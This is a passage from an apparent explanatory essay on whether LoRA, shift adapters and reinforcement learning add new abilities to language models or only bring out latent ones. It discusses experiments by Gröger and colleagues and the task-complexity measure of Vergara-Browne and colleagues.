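Gröger and colleagues tested the objection more directly by asking whether an adapted model needs to treat different inputs differently. Let ΔW be LoRA's addition to a weight matrix, z the list of numbers that reaches the matrix for one input, and μ the average of these lists over many inputs. The addition then changes the matrix's output by

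ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and the second varies. The researchers trained LoRA additions for 18 models on 17 tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions and text classification, then tested each term alone. The shared term was enough to keep 85% of the gain, but the models often kept most of the gain without it (61%, or as much as 84% when the researchers removed it in a different way).

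Gröger and colleagues then trained only a constant push, which they call a shift adapter. It is one list of numbers per layer, which the software adds to the layer's output for every input and at every word. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, this takes about 43,000 numbers, while the LoRA addition takes 9.2 million. Average accuracy over all the models and tasks was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
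| Unchanged model | 0.620 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.718 |
| LoRA | 0.745 |
| Shift adapter | 0.746 |

The shift adapter and LoRA also solved largely the same questions. Of the questions that one method newly solved, the other solved 82%, compared with 51% expected by chance.

A constant push cannot contain a separate answer for each new question, so the unchanged layers must work out how one question differs from another. This is good evidence that the skill was already there. But part of the gain may be trivial. Accuracy on DBpedia, where the model sorts articles into 14 categories, rose from 51% to 98%, and some of that rise could come from learning how to name the categories. Accuracy on algebra problems rose only from 30% to 39%.

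The same experiment on earlier versions of a model gives stronger support. OLMo-2-7B has public checkpoints, or copies saved during its main training. After 105 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, neither a shift adapter nor LoRA could raise the model's HellaSwag score clearly above what it would get by always giving the most common answer. After 449 billion tokens, the model scored only 28% on its own but 71% with a shift adapter. The adaptation data was the same both times, so the main training in between must have supplied the ability, even though the model's score without an adapter barely showed it.

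Gröger and colleagues also compared their shift adapters with the randomly altered copies that had done well on GSM8K, counting a copy as an expert only if it beat the original by at least 10 points on new questions. Of the problems that a trained shift adapter newly solved, the experts solved 1.36 times as many as chance would predict. Random changes and training therefore seem to bring out some of the same ability, though the overlap is modest.

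### An arbitrary cipher and a table

A model's main training cannot have taught it a rule that researchers invented afterwards. Gröger and colleagues used two such rules, a cipher that replaced the first letter of the input with another letter and a lookup table that assigned an unrelated word to each of the 26 possible first letters. The shared part of LoRA kept 84% of the gain for the cipher and 64% for the table, an average of 74%. It kept 88% for styles such as answering in French, and 92% for operations such as copying the input, which the models could already do.

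The shared part kept less of the gain on the invented rules, as expected, but it still kept 74%. A constant shift can evidently store some new information. When the researchers trained shift adapters on larger tables, the adapters recalled at most about 216 entries, from a table of 300. They recalled only 115 entries from a table of 500, while LoRA recalled about 95% of that table.

This weakens the third test, because a fixed push can sometimes be enough even when the content is new. Gröger and colleagues therefore add a condition. They call a capacity actualised if a constant push produces it on inputs outside the training data, and memorised if the gain appears only on items from the training data. After training on eight of the table's 26 letters, shift adapters answered 28% of the questions about those letters and 0.1% of those about the others. When trained on eight examples of a style,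 such as answering in French, they achieved 59% of the gain from 80 examples, with all gains measured on new inputs.

The researchers argue that the original model can already look something up and that adaptation only supplies the entries. As evidence, they averaged 24 shift adapters, each trained on a different table. With the average alone, the models answered with an invented entry 98% of the time. With a further adjustment that stored a particular table, they returned that table's entries 99% of the time.

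Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this account. When they put the entire table into the prompt with four worked examples, the score on the two invented rules rose by only about two points. This should have helped much more if the models already knew how to use such a table. The training may therefore have taught part of the lookup procedure as well as the entries.

### A gain that a constant cannot produce

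A third possibility, outside these two categories, is a gain that extends to new inputs but needs more than a constant push, as a new general skill might. Gröger and colleagues found a possible case when they gave models lists of made-up words and asked for the remainder when the total number of vowels is divided by three, a task where chance accuracy is 33%.

Before any adaptation, the researchers tried to read the right answer from the unchanged model's activations with a simple linear formula. For the vowel rule, both this formula and the shift adapters hardly beat chance, while a large LoRA addition reached 55% on one model and 52% on another, on words that had not appeared in training. For other rules, such as one that depends on the first letter, both the formula and the shift adapters worked. Across 24 combinations of model and rule, no shift adapter learned a rule on which the formula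 had failed.

LoRA seems to have added some ability to these two models, although 55% is far from mastery. But the formula detects only what a model has worked out before it starts to answer. A model might be able to count the vowels without extra training if it spelled out each word first, in which case the ability was already there.

A failure to learn can also result from too little training. Shift adapters trained on a small set of examples did not learn a rule about the number of words in the input, but those trained on 10,000 lists of made-up words learned a very similar rule.

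### A claim that no result could refute

The sceptic's objection is empty if any success by the changed model counts as proof that the ability was latent. Language models usually give every item in their vocabulary some probability, however small, so in that sense the original model could already produce every possible answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes an argument that reinforcement learning cannot extend a model because it never introduces a word choice that the base model didn't already have. Taken literally, the argument would also mean that a model that had only just learned to write sentences had a latent ability to prove an unsolved theorem.

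Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomically large number of attempts, even choosing words uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 150,000 items, a particular solution of 50 items would turn up about once in 10<sup>259</sup> tries. They respond that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

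That makes the claim testable, but only for a set limit on attempts. An ability that appears once in 1,000 attempts counts as latent if the limit is 1,024, but probably looks absent if it is 100. Researchers therefore need to choose the prompts, sampling settings and number of attempts before they see the results. Similarly, the linear formula predicts which rules a constant push can produce before anyone trains one.

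Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the yes-or-no question with a measurement. They define the complexity of a task, C(T), as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. C(T | θ) is the length of the shortest such program that may also use a model with weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is then

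I = C(T) − C(T | θ)

If a task needs a very long program without the model but only a very short one with it, the model already contained most of what the task requires. In experiments with three language models, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results on some tasks, and often a few kilobytes sufficed. After main training alone, some of these results required programs of up to several gigabytes. Further general training reduced the required size by several orders of magnitude, so it made the abilities much easier to reach even where they were already present.

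Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly. Any working program gives only an upper limit, because a shorter one may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also say that there is no principled length below which an adaptation counts as superficial, so whether an ability was already there is a matter of degree.

On this view, a change adds a capability to the extent that the change itself supplies the information the task needs. A case would be convincing if the original failed within a limit set in advance, the changed version succeeded on new examples, and the edit was not tiny compared with a program that does the task from scratch. An arbitrary lookup table easily meets the last condition, but it adds knowledge rather than a skill, because it cannot succeed on entries it was not given.

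### The same question for program code

An ordinary program usually gives the same output for the same input, so a tester looking for abilities it already has must vary the inputs and settings rather than run it 1,000 times on one problem. If a text editor already contains a spelling checker, switching it on releases a latent ability. The ability is added only when someone writes a checker for an editor that has none.

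When a repair copies one of a program's own statements to a new place, the ability is partly added and partly already there. The program already contained the statement, but the edit supplies the right combination of statement and place. In a program with 10,000 statements, specifying that combination takes about 27 bits.

The length of an edit can mislead unless it is compared with the length of a complete program for the task. The shortest hand-written program for EQU has 19 instructions, or about 90 bits, while TinyLoRA changes 13 numbers, or 208 bits. EQU is still the clearer case of an added capability, because Avida's original program contained almost none of those 90 bits. A program that solved school mathematics problems from scratch would be far longer than 208 bits, and the language model supplies nearly all of it.

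Some programs can do anything that their input describes. A Python interpreter will check spelling if a user types in the code for a spelling checker. If an ability counted as latent whenever some input could produce it, the interpreter would already have every ability that a program can have. So whether an ability was latent also depends on how much information the input supplies. Here the user supplied the spelling checker, just as a prompt that contains a whole lookup table supplies its entries.
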